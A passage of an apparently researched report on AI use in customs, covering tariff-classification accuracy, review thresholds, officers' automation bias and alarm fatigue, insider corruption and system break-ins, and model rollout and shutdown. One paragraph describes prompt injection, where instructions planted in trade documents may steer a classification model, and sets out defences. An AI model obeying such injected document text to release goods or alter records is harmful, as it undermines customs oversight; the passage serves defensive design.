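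The ruling covers who may do the work and sets no standard for accuracy. The six-digit limit leaves the final digits to the importer or a licensed broker, but it does not make the first six reliable. In the tests above, even the better systems got more than a third of six-digit codes wrong by the benchmarks' labels, except on easy products. Anyone who accepts a wrong six-digit code and adds four more digits will carry the error into the entry.

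Demand for complete codes is also growing, because every shipment to the United States now needs a ten-digit code regardless of value, according to Thomson Reuters. Small sellers without a broker may be tempted to rely on whatever code a general chatbot suggests.

The importer is responsible if the tariff code is wrong, according to Diaz Trade Law's *Even AI Needs A License* (2026). Importers should therefore keep the product details, the suggested code and their reason for accepting it. Aslett and colleagues recommend that analysts in customs administrations remain accountable for decisions that AI influences and be able to explain how the AI works.

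### Access to the current tariff

In the benchmark studies, giving a model the legal text improved accuracy more than any other measure. On a list of goods subject to export controls, DeepSeek V3.2 was right 3.2% of the time without the text and 78.6% with the search method of Wang and colleagues. A simpler search reached 78.0% on the same list. On the hard customs cases, the simpler search reached only 31.4%, compared with 58.3% for the method that moved down the tariff one level at a time.

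Giving a model more reference text does not always make it more accurate. When Lan and colleagues removed the tariff rules from the GPT-5 agent, its ten-digit accuracy fell from 46.8% to 36.7%. But when they added an expert-written guide to applying the rules, accuracy also fell, from 46.8% to 43.8%.

The system should search the tariff in force on the date of entry and record which version it used. It also needs a separate lookup for duty rates and temporary measures.

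### When a model should refuse

A classification tool can refuse to answer and pass the product to an expert. The right threshold depends on costs. If p is the probability that the code is right, a review costs r and an error costs e, then accepting the code without review is cheaper when

(1 − p) × e < r, or p > 1 − r/e

If a review costs $15 and an error costs $300, the tool should assign a code only when its confidence is above 95%. If codes scored at 95% are right only 75% of the time, accepting one has an expected cost of $75, five times the cost of a review. The scores therefore need to be calibrated before anyone sets a threshold.

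*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies this kind of cost rule to technical support requests. Evidence from customs is missing. Wang and colleagues' system can flag doubtful cases, but they did not test this feature.

Results from another field suggest that withholding a model's least confident answers for human review makes the rest modestly more accurate. *PolyRoute* (2026) tested software that sorts requests in twelve languages. Accuracy was 77.3% across all answers and 83.3% after the least confident fifth were withheld, so one in six of the remaining answers was still wrong. About 53% of the withheld answers were right, so reviewers would have spent about half their time confirming correct answers.

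Reviewers can save time by considering the duty at stake as well as the confidence score. If a model classifies a $200,000 consignment with 90% confidence, and the likely alternative code has a duty rate 10 percentage points higher, the expected loss is 0.1 × $20,000 = $2,000. For a $500 parcel with 60% confidence and a 5-point difference, it is 0.4 × $25 = $10. Reviewers should check the consignment first, despite its higher confidence score. Products that might need a licence require a separate rule, because a dangerous item can carry very little duty. Reviewers should also check cheap products that thousands of importers sell, since the same error may recur in every parcel.

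IAPS argues that checking a classification takes as much effort as making one, so reviewing every answer saves no labour. Review may still save labour when a system provides a shortlist and quotes the relevant notes. But the three codes suggested by Zhang and colleagues' system included the benchmark's answer for only 78.3% of products, so a reviewer who only picks from the list will sometimes have no correct option.

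### Limits on what a document can change

Developers can reduce the risk from injected instructions by passing the document to the model as marked data, separate from the operator's instructions. The model may still follow instructions in the document, so it should not be able to release goods, change a risk score or edit records. It can fill in a few fixed fields, such as material, weight and suggested code, and ordinary software can reject anything else. Customs can also have an officer review any document that contains text addressed to software, and can include documents with harmless injected instructions in its acceptance tests.

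None of this detects a false invoice. To detect one, customs needs records that the importer did not write, such as bank payments, the exporting country's declaration, the carrier's weight or an X-ray scan. In Ghana, bank records exposed the false clinker price. A model can help find differences between these records and the invoice, but it should get the records directly from the bank, carrier or foreign customs office, because a copy supplied by the importer could be as false as the invoice.

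## How officers respond to AI alerts

The usual safeguard against software that misreads a scan, a price or an invoice is to keep a "human in the loop". This assumes that officers will notice the software's errors and correct them. Experiments with professional baggage screeners only partly support that assumption. In some experiments, screeners using software found fewer bombs than the software had marked.

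### Accepting errors and dismissing correct alerts

Officers can trust an AI system too much or too little. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, might lead an officer to clear a scan because the software marked nothing, or to accept a wrong tariff code because it had a high confidence score. Alarm fatigue, also called the cry-wolf effect, leads officers to dismiss correct alerts because so many earlier ones were false.

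Researchers measure "compliance", how often people act on an alert, and "reliance", how often they agree with the software when it gives no alert. Neither rate is very informative unless researchers calculate it separately for cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong. Suppose 30 of 100 alerts are correct. An officer who acts on exactly those 30 has a compliance rate of 30%, but so does one who picks 30 alerts at random and catches only about nine of the correct ones.

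The same officer can show both automation bias and alarm fatigue in one shift. Telling officers to trust the software less might therefore reduce the bias but worsen the fatigue.

### Bombs hidden in electronic devices

Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, measured both failings in one experiment. They analysed the decisions of 98 screeners from an international airport, who each judged 384 X-ray images with up to 15 seconds per image. Forty-eight of the images showed a gun, knife or bomb built into a laptop or another electrical device.

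One group worked without help and saw the devices in separate trays. A second group also saw them in trays, but with red frames around possible explosives. A third group had the frames too, but the devices were inside packed bags, which are harder to read. Experts placed the frames by hand to imitate a detector that marks 75% of bombs and raises false alarms on 9% of images.

| | Devices in trays | Devices inside bags |
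|---|---|---|
| Marked bombs that screeners dismissed | 42% | 54% |
| Unmarked bombs that screeners missed | 60% | 82% |
| All bombs that screeners found | about 54% | about 39% |

The last row is calculated from the other two. For trays, it is 75% × 58% + 25% × 40%. Acting on every frame would have caught 75% of the bombs in each group.

With the devices in trays, screeners who had the frames still found more bombs than those without, although their false alarm rate nearly doubled. They acted on 58% of the correct alerts and 13% of the false ones, so they weren't dismissing alerts at random.

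Huegli and colleagues plausibly attribute the missed unmarked bombs to over-reliance on the software. However, no group searched packed bags without the frames, so many of those bombs may just have been hard to see. Each screener also saw only four unmarked bombs. The screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust do not settle the matter, because they had no significant correlation with either compliance or reliance.

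### Frequent false alarms and rare contraband

To find out whether false alarms cause people to dismiss alerts, researchers have to vary how often the alerts are right. The same three researchers had done this in an earlier experiment with 122 screeners, Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*. CASRA's *Science & Security* (2021) gives these figures for the three simulated aids:

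| Aid | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Hit rate of alerts | Alerts acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical of airports at the time | 86% | 20% | 30% | 28% |
| Fewer false alarms | 60% | 5% | 50% | 48% |
| Switched on for a quarter of bags | 21% | 5% | 30% | 32% |

Screeners acted on alerts about as often as the alerts were right. With the 86% aid, they dismissed around half of the correct alerts for bare explosives, which lack the wires and detonator that make a complete bomb recognisable. They found 79% to 88% of complete bombs with every aid, even the one that marked only 21%.

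The hit rate would be much lower at a port. The figures in the table imply that about 9% of the images contained explosives. If only 1% had, the 86% aid would have had a hit rate of 4%, and if one container in a thousand held contraband, the hit rate would be 0.4%. We can't predict an exact compliance rate from that number, but officers who experience more than 200 false alarms for each correct one have good reason to expect the next alert to be false.

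Screeners who search without software also detect fewer threats when threats are rare. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this happens because they become less inclined to report a threat. Airports use threat image projection partly to counter this. Together with covert tests, it raises the share of images containing prohibited items to about 2–4%. The share was at least 12.5% in the experiments described here, so they probably understate how much screeners would miss in ordinary work.

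### Alerts in the wrong place

An alert can also distract an officer from another item in the same image. Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues tested this with 99 screeners and a simulated explosives detector (*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, 2025). For some screeners, all the false alerts fell on bags without prohibited items. For others, some or all fell on a harmless part of a bag that held a gun or knife elsewhere. Screeners who received these misplaced alerts had a detection rate for knives about 8 percentage points lower. The effect on guns, which are easier to recognise, was smaller and less consistent.

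The same experiment gives the best evidence for human review. Screeners found 90% to 93% of bombs, though the software marked only 75%, so they must have found at least three in five of the unmarked ones. These bombs were not built into electronic devices, and 60% of the alerts were correct. People seem to be good at finding what a detector misses when they can recognise the item themselves and most alerts are correct.

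*Assisted Target Recognition for X-ray Cargo Scanning* (Sterchi and Visser, 2017) found a similar distraction in cargo scans when it tested 67 employees of Dutch and Swiss customs. Some had neither training nor alerts, some had four months of training but no alerts, and some had both. The simulated software marked 75% of the contraband, and half of its alerts were correct.

Alerts for cigarettes, weapons and narcotics raised the detection rate without adding false alarms. They helped most with guns, which were small and easy to overlook. Officers who had alerts for anomalies in the container's walls and structure found more contraband hidden there but missed more in the freight. A new detector can therefore make officers worse at finding things it wasn't designed to detect, and an acceptance test that covers only the detector's own targets would not show this.

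### How far the baggage results apply to cargo

The customs study suggests that the pattern carries over, but the percentages may not. WCO News' *The challenges of X-ray image analysis and the value of training* notes that vehicle scanners use X-ray doses about ten times those of conventional machines, and that their images are harder to compare with a suitcase scan. Skill may not transfer fully either. Galea's *Human factors in cargo X-ray examination systems* (2009) found significant differences in performance between baggage and postal screening and suggested that they may be separate fields of expertise.

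Airport screeners can open a suspicious bag within minutes, while searching a container can occupy a customs team for hours. Customs officers are therefore under more pressure to dismiss an alert than screeners are.

Most of these experiments also come from one group of Swiss researchers. That makes the methods easy to compare, but other teams should repeat the work with cargo, realistic inspection costs and much rarer contraband.

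### Better price information in Madagascar

Unlike screeners in a bomb-detection experiment, customs inspectors sometimes gain from overlooking fraud. *Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?*, a field study in Madagascar, shows how this can limit the value of good information. The study examined advice from human specialists rather than AI. GasyNet, a public-private partnership that assists the customs administration, sent inspectors reports on what the goods in particular declarations should have cost.

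GasyNet wrote reports for only about one declaration in twenty, mostly risky ones, so comparing these with the rest would have exaggerated the reports' effect. Declarations with the same risk score were more likely to get a report in some ports and months than in others. The researchers used this variation to estimate the effect, assuming that it affected inspectors' behaviour only through the reports.

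Without a report, inspectors recorded fraud in 3.2% of declarations. The reports raised that share by 21.7 percentage points. Tax collected rose by only 5.2%, although importers had declared values about 37% below GasyNet's. Each report still brought in an average of $441, more than its cost of about $250.

Inspectors responded least when the most money was at stake. Where importers had declared half of GasyNet's value, inspectors raised the declared value by about 22% in smaller cases, but by only 10% where the tax due exceeded $10,000. They also cleared heavily undervalued large declarations faster than similar small ones. Errors in GasyNet's prices or bulk discounts could explain the smaller increases, but inspectors who honestly doubted GasyNet's values would be unlikely to clear the goods faster. The study concludes that corruption probably weakened the alerts' effect.

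How managers measured performance may have contributed. One measure was the share of declarations with a report in which the inspector found fraud. An inspector could score well by recording a fraud and making a small correction, which the study calls "box-ticking".

The researchers also ran a randomised trial on high-risk declarations for 14 weeks from October 2018. Among those without a GasyNet report, 992 received detailed comments from customs' own risk unit, 196 carried a notice that someone would review the inspector's work, and 4,733 received neither. The comments raised recorded fraud from 3.2% to 6.3% and tax by 1%. Only comments that gave a price, a weight or an earlier transaction improved these results. An AI alert that shows such evidence is therefore likely to be more useful than a risk score alone.

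Notifying inspectors of a later review led them to scan more shipments, but they found no more fraud and collected no more tax. The notice mentioned no penalties, and in a survey only 6% of inspectors said that customs punished unethical behaviour. The trial also followed a period of strikes and overlapped with a presidential election, so monitoring might work better elsewhere. World Bank commentary on the trial concludes that better information has limited benefits where corruption is widespread.

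### Who sees the scan and who decides

The effect of an alert depends on what the administration lets the officer see and decide. The table roughly compares four arrangements, using the results for bombs in electronic devices. The first row comes from the experiment. The others assume that screeners would behave the same way and that a search always finds the bomb.

| Arrangement | Bombs found, devices in trays | Bombs found, devices inside bags |
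|---|---|---|
| Officers see every image and may dismiss alerts | 54% | 39% |
| Officers see only marked images and may dismiss alerts | 44% | 35% |
| Every alert leads to a search, and nobody looks at the other images | 75% | 75% |
| Every alert leads to a search, and officers look at the other images | 85% | 80% |

Direct evidence supports searching every bag the system marks. In a test of screeners at two airports, Hättenschwiler, Sterchi and colleagues (2018), in *Automation in airport security X-ray screening of cabin baggage*, found that this detected more explosives than letting screeners dismiss alerts, with slightly more false alarms. Marks on the screen helped screeners with under a year's experience find both complete bombs and bare explosives, but helped experienced screeners only with bare explosives.

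In alarm-only screening, which an industry representative describes in a&s Adria's *Inside the Transformation of Airport X-Ray Screening*, officers see only the scans that the software flags, which saves the most labour. An administration that uses this method should not also leave officers free to dismiss alerts because, as the table shows, it would then be exposed to both the software's misses and the officers' mistaken dismissals.

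Customs cannot simply search every container that triggers an alert. At a 9% false alarm rate, a port that scans 1,000 containers a day would have to search about 90 lawful ones. It could instead send each alert to a second officer who doesn't know the first one's opinion, or use a detection dog or another scan before anyone unloads the container.

Officers could also record their own judgement before the alert appears. The alert then can't influence their first search, and the record shows whether they changed their minds. Nobody appears to have tested this with customs officers or baggage screeners. It would take longer, and some officers might stick to their first answer, so an administration could begin with a random share of scans.

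*Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system* compares inspectors' verdicts with a detection model's on 33,819 security scans and reports that they disagreed on 6,397, or 19%. Based on its counts, inspectors found 90% of the contraband and wrongly rejected 5% of the harmless scans, while the model found 96% and wrongly rejected 20%. The paper's table has no category for contraband that both missed, so the true detection rates may be lower.

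Inspectors cleared 5,313 scans that the model rejected. An expert later judged that the inspectors were right about 84% of these, but the other 840 contained contraband. If inspectors had been free to dismiss the model's alerts, about a tenth of the contraband would have got through, so being right most of the time is not enough reason to give them that freedom.

### Making review effective

Officers need enough time to form their own opinion of each alert. If four officers share 1,200 alerts in an eight-hour shift, they have at most 96 seconds for each, even if they take no breaks. European airport rules require a break of at least ten minutes after about 20 minutes of continuous screening. An administration that can't provide enough time should add staff or openly raise the alert threshold, because otherwise officers will dismiss alerts and nobody will know which ones.

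Officers also need authority to overrule the software. Ghana's March directive removed half of that authority by barring officers from lowering the system's values. But dismissing an alert can be much riskier than searching something the software didn't flag. In the experiment with devices in trays, participants missed about 32 of every 100 bombs by dismissing correct alerts and found 10 that the software hadn't marked. For dangerous goods, it makes sense to let any officer order a further check but to require a second opinion before anyone dismisses an alert.

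Feedback should cover clearances as well as alerts. Customs can send officers the results of random inspections and later seizures. Images with inserted contraband give officers practice and quicker feedback. CASRA reports that about 11 hours of computer training improved cargo screeners' detection by 8% and cut false alarms by 6%. CASRA makes the training software, but Sterchi and Visser's study also found that training helped customs officers.

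Tests during normal work should include cases in which the software is wrong. Customs can insert some test items that the software marks, some that it leaves unmarked, and some false marks on harmless cargo. An officer who misses mainly unmarked items may be relying too much on the software, especially if they find similar items when it is switched off. An officer who dismisses marked items may have alarm fatigue.

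For every case, the system should record the software's output, the officer's decision and reason, the time taken, and whatever customs later learns about the goods. It should record agreements in as much detail as reversals, because automation bias shows up when an officer agrees with a wrong output.

### Why a low override rate is ambiguous

An override rate near zero may mean that the software is almost always right. It may also mean that officers accept whatever the software suggests, have no time to check, or fear discipline if they disagree. A high rate may mean that officers are correcting poor software or ignoring good software.

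Suppose software suggests 1,000 tariff codes at each of two ports, and officers at each port change ten of them, an override rate of 1%. At one port, only those ten codes are wrong, so the officers catch every error. At the other, 200 codes are wrong, and the officers catch 5% of them.

Rechecking the accepted codes would reveal the difference between the two ports, which the override rate doesn't show. If experts recheck 200 randomly chosen accepted codes at each port without seeing the software's answer, they should find no errors at the first port and about 38 at the second.

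## Misuse by insiders, intruders and authorities

An officer who clears a container despite a high risk score may have made a mistake or taken a bribe. A single case rarely shows which, but thousands together can reveal corruption, as they did at Madagascar's main port.

### Steered inspections in Madagascar

Many customs administrations use software that assigns declarations to inspectors at random, so that nobody can choose a friendly inspector. At the port of Toamasina, each new declaration was supposed to go to the active inspector with the fewest pending cases. This software did not use AI, but assignment also matters when AI scores the risk, because an accurate score is of little use if a corrupt inspector receives the case.

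Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption in Customs*, tested whether the assignments were really random. Faster inspectors handle more cases, so the researchers compared each inspector's share of one broker's declarations with the same inspector's share of all declarations in that half-year:

excess share = share of the broker's declarations − share of all declarations

Suppose an inspector handles 10% of all declarations, and a broker files 173, the average at the port. Under random assignment, the inspector should receive about 17 of the broker's declarations, and would receive more than 27 less than 1% of the time. If the inspector handled 52, or 30%, the excess share would be 20 percentage points. The researchers simulated random assignment thousands of times, allowing for uncertainty about each inspector's speed, and flagged the inspector-broker pairs that met far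 more often than chance could explain.

These pairs accounted for 10.3% of declarations between January 2015 and November 2017. The figure was 0% to 1% for tax-free imports and for imports by trusted traders, whose goods customs did not inspect. In both cases, there was little reason to pay for a lenient inspector.

Declarations with a higher excess share had higher tax rates, higher risk scores and lower declared prices, yet inspectors were more lenient with them. For every 10 percentage points of excess share, clearance took about 20% less time, and the chance that the inspector recorded a fraud fell by 2.8 percentage points, compared with an average of 8%. The researchers did not observe any bribes. They tested innocent explanations, such as heavy workloads and familiarity with a broker, and none accounted for the pattern.

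Without the scheme, tax on the suspicious declarations would have been an estimated 26% higher, and the port's total revenue an estimated 3% higher. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55% of the losses.

The real losses from corruption were probably larger, because the test can't detect a bribe agreed after an inspector is randomly assigned. If every inspector took bribes, brokers wouldn't need to choose a particular one, and the test would detect no corruption.

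Most of the steering happened in the software's initial assignment, which suggested that the IT department was involved. An outside auditor found that staff used the system's administrator account several times a day, although such an account is normally needed only a few times a year.

### A new assignment system and a way around it

After seeing early results, customs sanctioned several inspectors and suspended the head of the IT department. On November 18, 2017, it gave the job of assigning declarations to GasyNet, the partner that already supplied its risk scores. The suspicious pairings almost disappeared, which is the best evidence that they were not accidental.

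About four months later, the manipulation resumed. IT staff had found a way to keep some declarations from reaching GasyNet, and over the following months they withheld 1,275 of the 17,736 declarations filed under the new system, or about 7%. The withheld declarations had initial prices about 20% lower, relative to the usual price for the goods, than those GasyNet assigned. When a withheld declaration also went to an inspector who handled that broker's declarations unusually often, Chalendard and colleagues estimated that honest treatment would have more than doubled the tax.

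Comparing GasyNet's list of assigned declarations with customs' list of cleared ones was enough to expose the withholding, yet it seems to have gone on for roughly eight months before anyone uncovered it. Customs should compare the lists every day and send the result to someone outside the IT department.

### False inspection results in the training data

A corrupt inspection also affects later risk scores. When an inspector finds fraud but records the declaration as honest, the next model trains on a false label. This differs from selective labels, where goods have no label because nobody inspected them. More inspections by the same officer would add more false labels.

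Suppose officers inspect 500 declarations of furniture at suspiciously low prices, and 200 are fraudulent. A corrupt inspector who is protecting a broker handles 250 of them, including 150 of the frauds, and records them all as honest. Other inspectors find the remaining 50 frauds. The training data therefore show 50 frauds in 500 declarations, and the model learns a fraud rate of 10% for such declarations instead of the true 40%. The broker has no recorded frauds, and other importers who understate furniture prices also get lower risk scores.

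Deleting the corrupt inspector's results would not fully repair the data. Because the broker steered the worst cases to that inspector, the remaining records show fraud in only 50 of 250 declarations, or 20%. Customs would have to recheck some of the inspector's cases using independent evidence. In Toamasina, the researchers estimated the missing tax from exporting countries' price records and container weights measured by the port's terminal operator. Customs could use the same data to identify doubtful "honest" labels before training.

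False labels can also make a good model look bad. Each time a corrupt inspector clears a fraud that the model flagged, the case counts as a false alarm. Managers who see many false alarms may raise the threshold for a flag, which lets more fraud through.

The researchers in Madagascar did not train a model on the port's records, so nobody knows how much the scheme would have distorted one. But distortion was possible, because inspectors recorded less fraud in declarations that were riskier than average.

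### Port workers and honest importers

Some insiders never use customs software. The World Customs Organization's *Unprecedented scale of criminal infiltration of global cargo supply chains* (2025) summarises a joint project with the Australian Border Force that analysed more than 2,600 drug seizures from 2023 and 2024. The analysts judged that someone employed in the maritime supply chain had helped in 68% of cases, either for money or under threat.

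These cases made up a much smaller share by weight, about 41% of the 1,347 tonnes seized, according to the full report, the World Customs Organization's *Infiltration of maritime cargo supply chains* (2025). The analysts sometimes inferred an insider's involvement from the smuggling method, and their data came disproportionately from Europe. The figures also exclude undetected shipments. Cocaine seizures from containers fell by about a third in seven European countries between 2023 and 2024, but the drug's price and availability did not change.

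In many of these cases, insiders used logistics data to choose a lawful container, and others hid drugs in it without the importer's knowledge. In 15 cases, port workers moved drugs from a container likely to attract attention into one from a lower-risk origin. A model that scores the second container's declaration may correctly rate the importer as honest and still miss the drugs. The report therefore calls for targeting "beyond the import declaration level". Unexplained stops, changes in weight and unscheduled movements inside a port would be more useful signs than the importer's history.

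Vetting workers helps only up to a point, because an identity card can keep strangers out but can't stop a cardholder from taking a bribe later. The Australian Criminal Intelligence Commission describes an identity card scheme for people who work in Australia's seaports. It also reports that an investigation of workers inside Sydney's ports led to the seizure of about 500 kg of cocaine in September 2025.

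### Break-ins at customs and port systems

Intruders have released goods in Bangladesh by logging in as customs officials. The Daily Star's *NBR server breached, again* reports that between 2016 and 2018 they used the accounts of two officials who had left their posts to release 3,337 consignments worth 8.5 billion taka. Prothom Alo's *Frauds access NBR server, release goods worth billions* adds that customs had closed one of the accounts, but somebody reopened it and it stayed active for two years.

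The released goods included 22 containers that customs had selected for physical examination and the system had locked, according to The Daily Star's *Detectives in the dark*. The intruders released them by removing the lock.

In 2022, Bangladesh added one-time passwords and tied each account to particular devices, but the break-ins continued. The Daily Star's *Cybergangs breaking into NBR server at will* describes at least 114 intrusions between January and May 2024 through the accounts of two serving officials, neither of whom received a one-time password. An outside security specialist therefore suspected that insiders had helped. Customs stopped one container of cigarettes, but another left the port before officers could intercept it, so its contents are unknown.

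The same article reports that intruders released at least 48 imports between January 2019 and September 2024, using the accounts of at least 27 officials, some of them retired or dead. Officers seized 12 of these consignments. Their declared value was about 12.6 million taka, but they contained cigarettes and alcohol worth 1.24 billion, nearly 100 times as much.

Criminals have also broken into a port company's systems. In January 2026, an Amsterdam appeals court sentenced a man to seven years in prison for hacking a container terminal in Antwerp, according to The Record's *Dutch court sentences hacker who used port systems to smuggle cocaine*. An employee installed the malware used in the hack. The hacker had bribed the employee, according to Paganini (2026) in *Dutch court convicts hacker who exploited port networks for drug trafficking*. The malware remained active for months and gave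 access to systems that managed containers, gates and staff passes. The court also convicted the man of helping to organise a shipment of 210 kg of cocaine, which Dutch authorities intercepted in Rotterdam. He has appealed.

None of these accounts describes intruders using AI. Officials' passwords, ordinary malware and a bribed employee were enough.

### Scores used for purposes nobody tested

An authority can misuse a score it has legitimate access to, often without meaning to. For example, one official may test a score for one decision, and a colleague may later use it for another.

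Revenue targets can reward corruption. Inspectors in Toamasina could earn bonuses for speed, fraud detection and the tax they raised. The most corrupt collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues because they had steered the most valuable cases to themselves, so a manager who ranked staff by revenue would have rewarded them. A model tuned to meet a revenue target has a similar weakness, since collections rise whether customs stops a fraud or overcharges an honest importer.

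Scores for single shipments can also mislead when an authority uses them to judge a company or person. Suppose a model wrongly flags 1% of lawful shipments, and an honest importer brings in 200 a year. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one flag is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Investigating every importer with a flagged shipment would therefore mean investigating most honest importers of that size. The model would be as accurate as before, but its error rate would no longer show how often the decision to investigate was wrong.

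Cargo data can also be relevant to travellers, for instance when a smuggler flies in to collect a shipment. American officials screen both cargo and travellers at one national targeting centre. But a test on cargo can't measure how often a score would wrongly single out a traveller, and stopping a person at an airport is different from opening a box. An authority that wants to use the score on travellers needs a separate test and a legal basis for that use.

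### The American "Detective Border"

The White House's August 2026 report on transshipment shows how shipment data could feed into trade policy. It describes a planned AI system, called the "Detective Border", that would check routes and factory capacity and also use ownership records and X-ray images. Some passages in the report describe the system as already running, but Fortune (2026) reported that the administration was still developing it.

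The report draws on estimates of transshipment from Goldman Sachs, the White House Council of Economic Advisers, the Commerce Department and two firms that analyse supply chains with AI, Exiger and Altana. They count different things:

| Estimate by | Annual value | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | $40 billion | Rerouted trade, estimated from 2023 data |
| Council of Economic Advisers | $34–90 billion | Products that the US buys less from China and more from a country that buys more of them from China |
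| Exiger | $51–100 billion | Shipments with matching codes, timing and values, and an upper bound for the wider trade |
| Commerce Department | $109 billion | The fall in Chinese imports of products that the US now buys more from elsewhere |
| Altana | $303 billion | Goods that pass through a facility in another country |

The Commerce Department also made a stricter estimate of $67 billion for Mexico, India and Vietnam. This estimate counted goods when the same product entered a local region from China and left that region for the United States in the same quarter. It can still include lawful trade, such as when a factory in a Vietnamese province exports its own chairs to the United States while local shops import Chinese ones.

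The definition of a suspicious shipment is a bigger problem than the matching. The report calls goods "China-linked" if they show signs such as Chinese parts, owners or financing, even when the importer declares another origin. It accepts that some imports comply with current origin rules but argues that they violate the spirit of the law. A model trained to find China-linked goods could therefore apply the definition correctly and still flag a lawful shipment. Arnold & Porter's *White House Transshipment Report Signals Increased Scrutiny of Country-of-Origin Claims* (2026) notes that the report changes no tariff or origin rule, but uses a broad definition and signals possible changes.

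The White House also proposes penalty tariffs, sanctions or loss of market access for countries that reroute goods to avoid tariffs. It names more than 40 with an elevated risk, including Canada, Japan and the European Union. *Peter Navarro rips into China in White House report* (Boak, 2026) describes the report as being more about other countries' help with tariff avoidance than about China. A count of flagged shipments would be poor evidence against a country, because large trading partners would look worst simply by trading more. With a 2% false alarm rate, a million lawful shipments from one country would produce 20,000 flags.

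The White House makes a reasonable case for the system, arguing that people can't compare routes and production capacity for every shipment and that AI should help customs tell real factories from relabelling operations.

Critics have mostly attacked the policy. Trade experts told Rogelberg (2026) that the administration's own tariffs encouraged evasion, and the White House accepts that setting different rates for different countries can do so. Ang (2026) reported that Beijing rejected the accusations, and CP24's *White House says transshipped goods cost US$19B-$26B in lost tariffs* (2026) reported that the Chinese embassy objected to deals made at China's expense. These responses do not establish whether the system can identify a false origin, and the White House does not appear to have published an error rate for it. There is no public evidence that officials have used its scores to punish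 a country or a lawful trader.

### Controls for each kind of misuse

| Who might misuse the system | What to prevent | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and brokers | Choosing who checks a declaration | Assignment by a separate body, statistical tests of pairings, rotation |
| IT administrators | Switching off a check or hiding a change | Approval by a second person, logs they cannot alter, daily comparison of lists |
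| Port workers | Tampering with lawful cargo | Independent weighing, records of container movements |
| Intruders | Acting through an official's account | Prompt closure of old accounts, checks on unusual logins |
| Authorities | Using a score for an untested purpose | Written purpose limits, a new test for each use |

Separating duties means that nobody can both change a risk rule and release the goods it affects. Two people should have to approve the release of a locked container, each through a separate system, because the intruders in Bangladesh had more than one official's password. Outsourcing a task doesn't by itself separate duties. GasyNet both scored declarations and chose their inspectors, so someone should have audited its assignments as well.

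Customs should immediately copy its logs to a server that its own administrators can't change. The logs should also record which inspectors are logged in and exactly when the system assigns each declaration. Toamasina's system recorded neither, so the researchers could identify suspicious pairs but not the individual steered declarations. In Bangladesh, comparing logins with the one-time passwords sent would have exposed all 114 intrusions, because the system had sent no password for any of them.

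Few people need to see the complete risk rules, and customs should record who looks them up. Inspectors still need the reasons for a particular flag. Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues (2020) found that specific evidence helped inspectors in Madagascar find more fraud, so keeping details of individual cases from them would make fraud harder to find.

Rotating inspectors makes lasting corrupt arrangements harder. In Toamasina, an inspector's time at the port was the strongest predictor of suspicious pairings, and newcomers had the fewest. But rotation also moves experienced officers away from trade they know well, and it would not have removed the IT staff who steered the declarations. Administrators should rotate too, or at least have their accounts regularly reviewed by outsiders.

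Electronic container monitors may help guard against misuse by port workers. The World Customs Organization's *Integrity of global cargo supply chains* describes devices that can track a container in real time. A record of an unexpected opening would be useful even when the declaration is true, provided the workers who handle the container can't edit the record.

A purpose limit should name the decision a score supports, the kind of case it was tested on, and who may see it. Anyone who wants to use the score for another decision should first have to test it on that decision and get approval from an official who would not benefit from the new use. Publishing the approved uses would let traders and courts notice when an authority departs from them.

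All these controls work only if someone acts on the problems they reveal, which can be risky in a corrupt administration. Drawing on the reforms in Madagascar, the World Bank commentary recommends that governments give technical staff political backing and protect them from retaliation.

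## Testing, shutdown, fallback and legal accountability

A customs administration needs a way to shut down faulty software while keeping trade moving. It has to prepare the procedure before switching on a new version, because officers may not have the time to devise one during a failure or the authority to use it.

### One model change from first test to rollback

The table sets out one way an administration could replace its old risk model with a retrained version at every port.

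| Step | What customs measures | Who decides | What stops the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on recent data | Hit rate and detection rate on inspected declarations newer than the training data, in total and by type of goods | A test team separate from the developers | The new model does worse than the old one overall or on an important type of goods |
| Shadow mode | Missing scores, speed, and fraud in a sample of the declarations on which the models disagree | Head of risk management | The new model's extra selections contain less fraud than those it drops |
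| Release at one port | Hit rate, fraud in random inspections, delays, complaints | Head of risk management and the port's director | Any limit in the stop rule |
| Full release | The same measures at each port | Oversight committee | A limit breached at any port halts the release there |
| Monitoring | The same measures every week, plus drift alarms | Duty manager | Any limit in the stop rule |
| Suspension | Time taken to stop, number of declarations affected | Duty manager, without asking permission | An official outside the project must approve a restart |
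| Rollback | Whether the old version still gives the same scores to a stored set of declarations | Duty manager and IT staff | If the scores differ, officers use the manual procedure |

In shadow mode, the new model scores every live declaration, but officers act only on the old model's scores. This reveals practical faults such as missing fields and slow responses, but it can't show by itself which model finds more fraud. Suppose each model selects 450 declarations a week at one port, and 300 are on both lists. Officers inspect the old model's 450 and find fraud in 45 of the 150 that only the old model chose. Nobody inspects the 150 that only the new model chose, so nobody knows whether they contain more fraud.

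Customs can fill this gap by inspecting a random 50 of those 150 each week, without telling officers which model chose them. If officers find 80 frauds in 200 such inspections over four weeks, the hit rate is 40%, compared with 30% for the declarations that the new model would drop. At those rates, customs would catch about 15 more frauds a week with the new model, using the same number of inspections. These inspections are not strictly shadow mode, because the new model affects which boxes officers open.

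Starting at one port limits the damage if the new model performs badly, but the port may not be typical. A port that handles mostly grain would be a poor test for a model that will later score parcels. Traders can also move to another port if inspections become stricter. The administration gets a fairer comparison if it randomly assigns each declaration at the port to the old or the new model.

Aslett and colleagues recommend "control gates", points at which a committee must approve a project before it continues. The gates run from a first review of the idea, through checks that the system and its users are ready, to reviews after launch and after deactivation. In their model policy, the committee meets once a quarter under the director of modernisation. Quarterly meetings may be enough to approve new versions, but if only the committee could stop a model, a fault that began the day after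 a meeting could last three months. The director may also be the official with the most to lose if a model is stopped.

The same note rates automated cargo inspection as low risk and selectivity as high risk. These ratings are illustrative and describe the potential for ethical, reputational or other harm relative to other uses. An administration that set testing levels by them could test its image-reading software too little, since a missed weapon may do more harm than a needless inspection.

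### A stop rule with numbers

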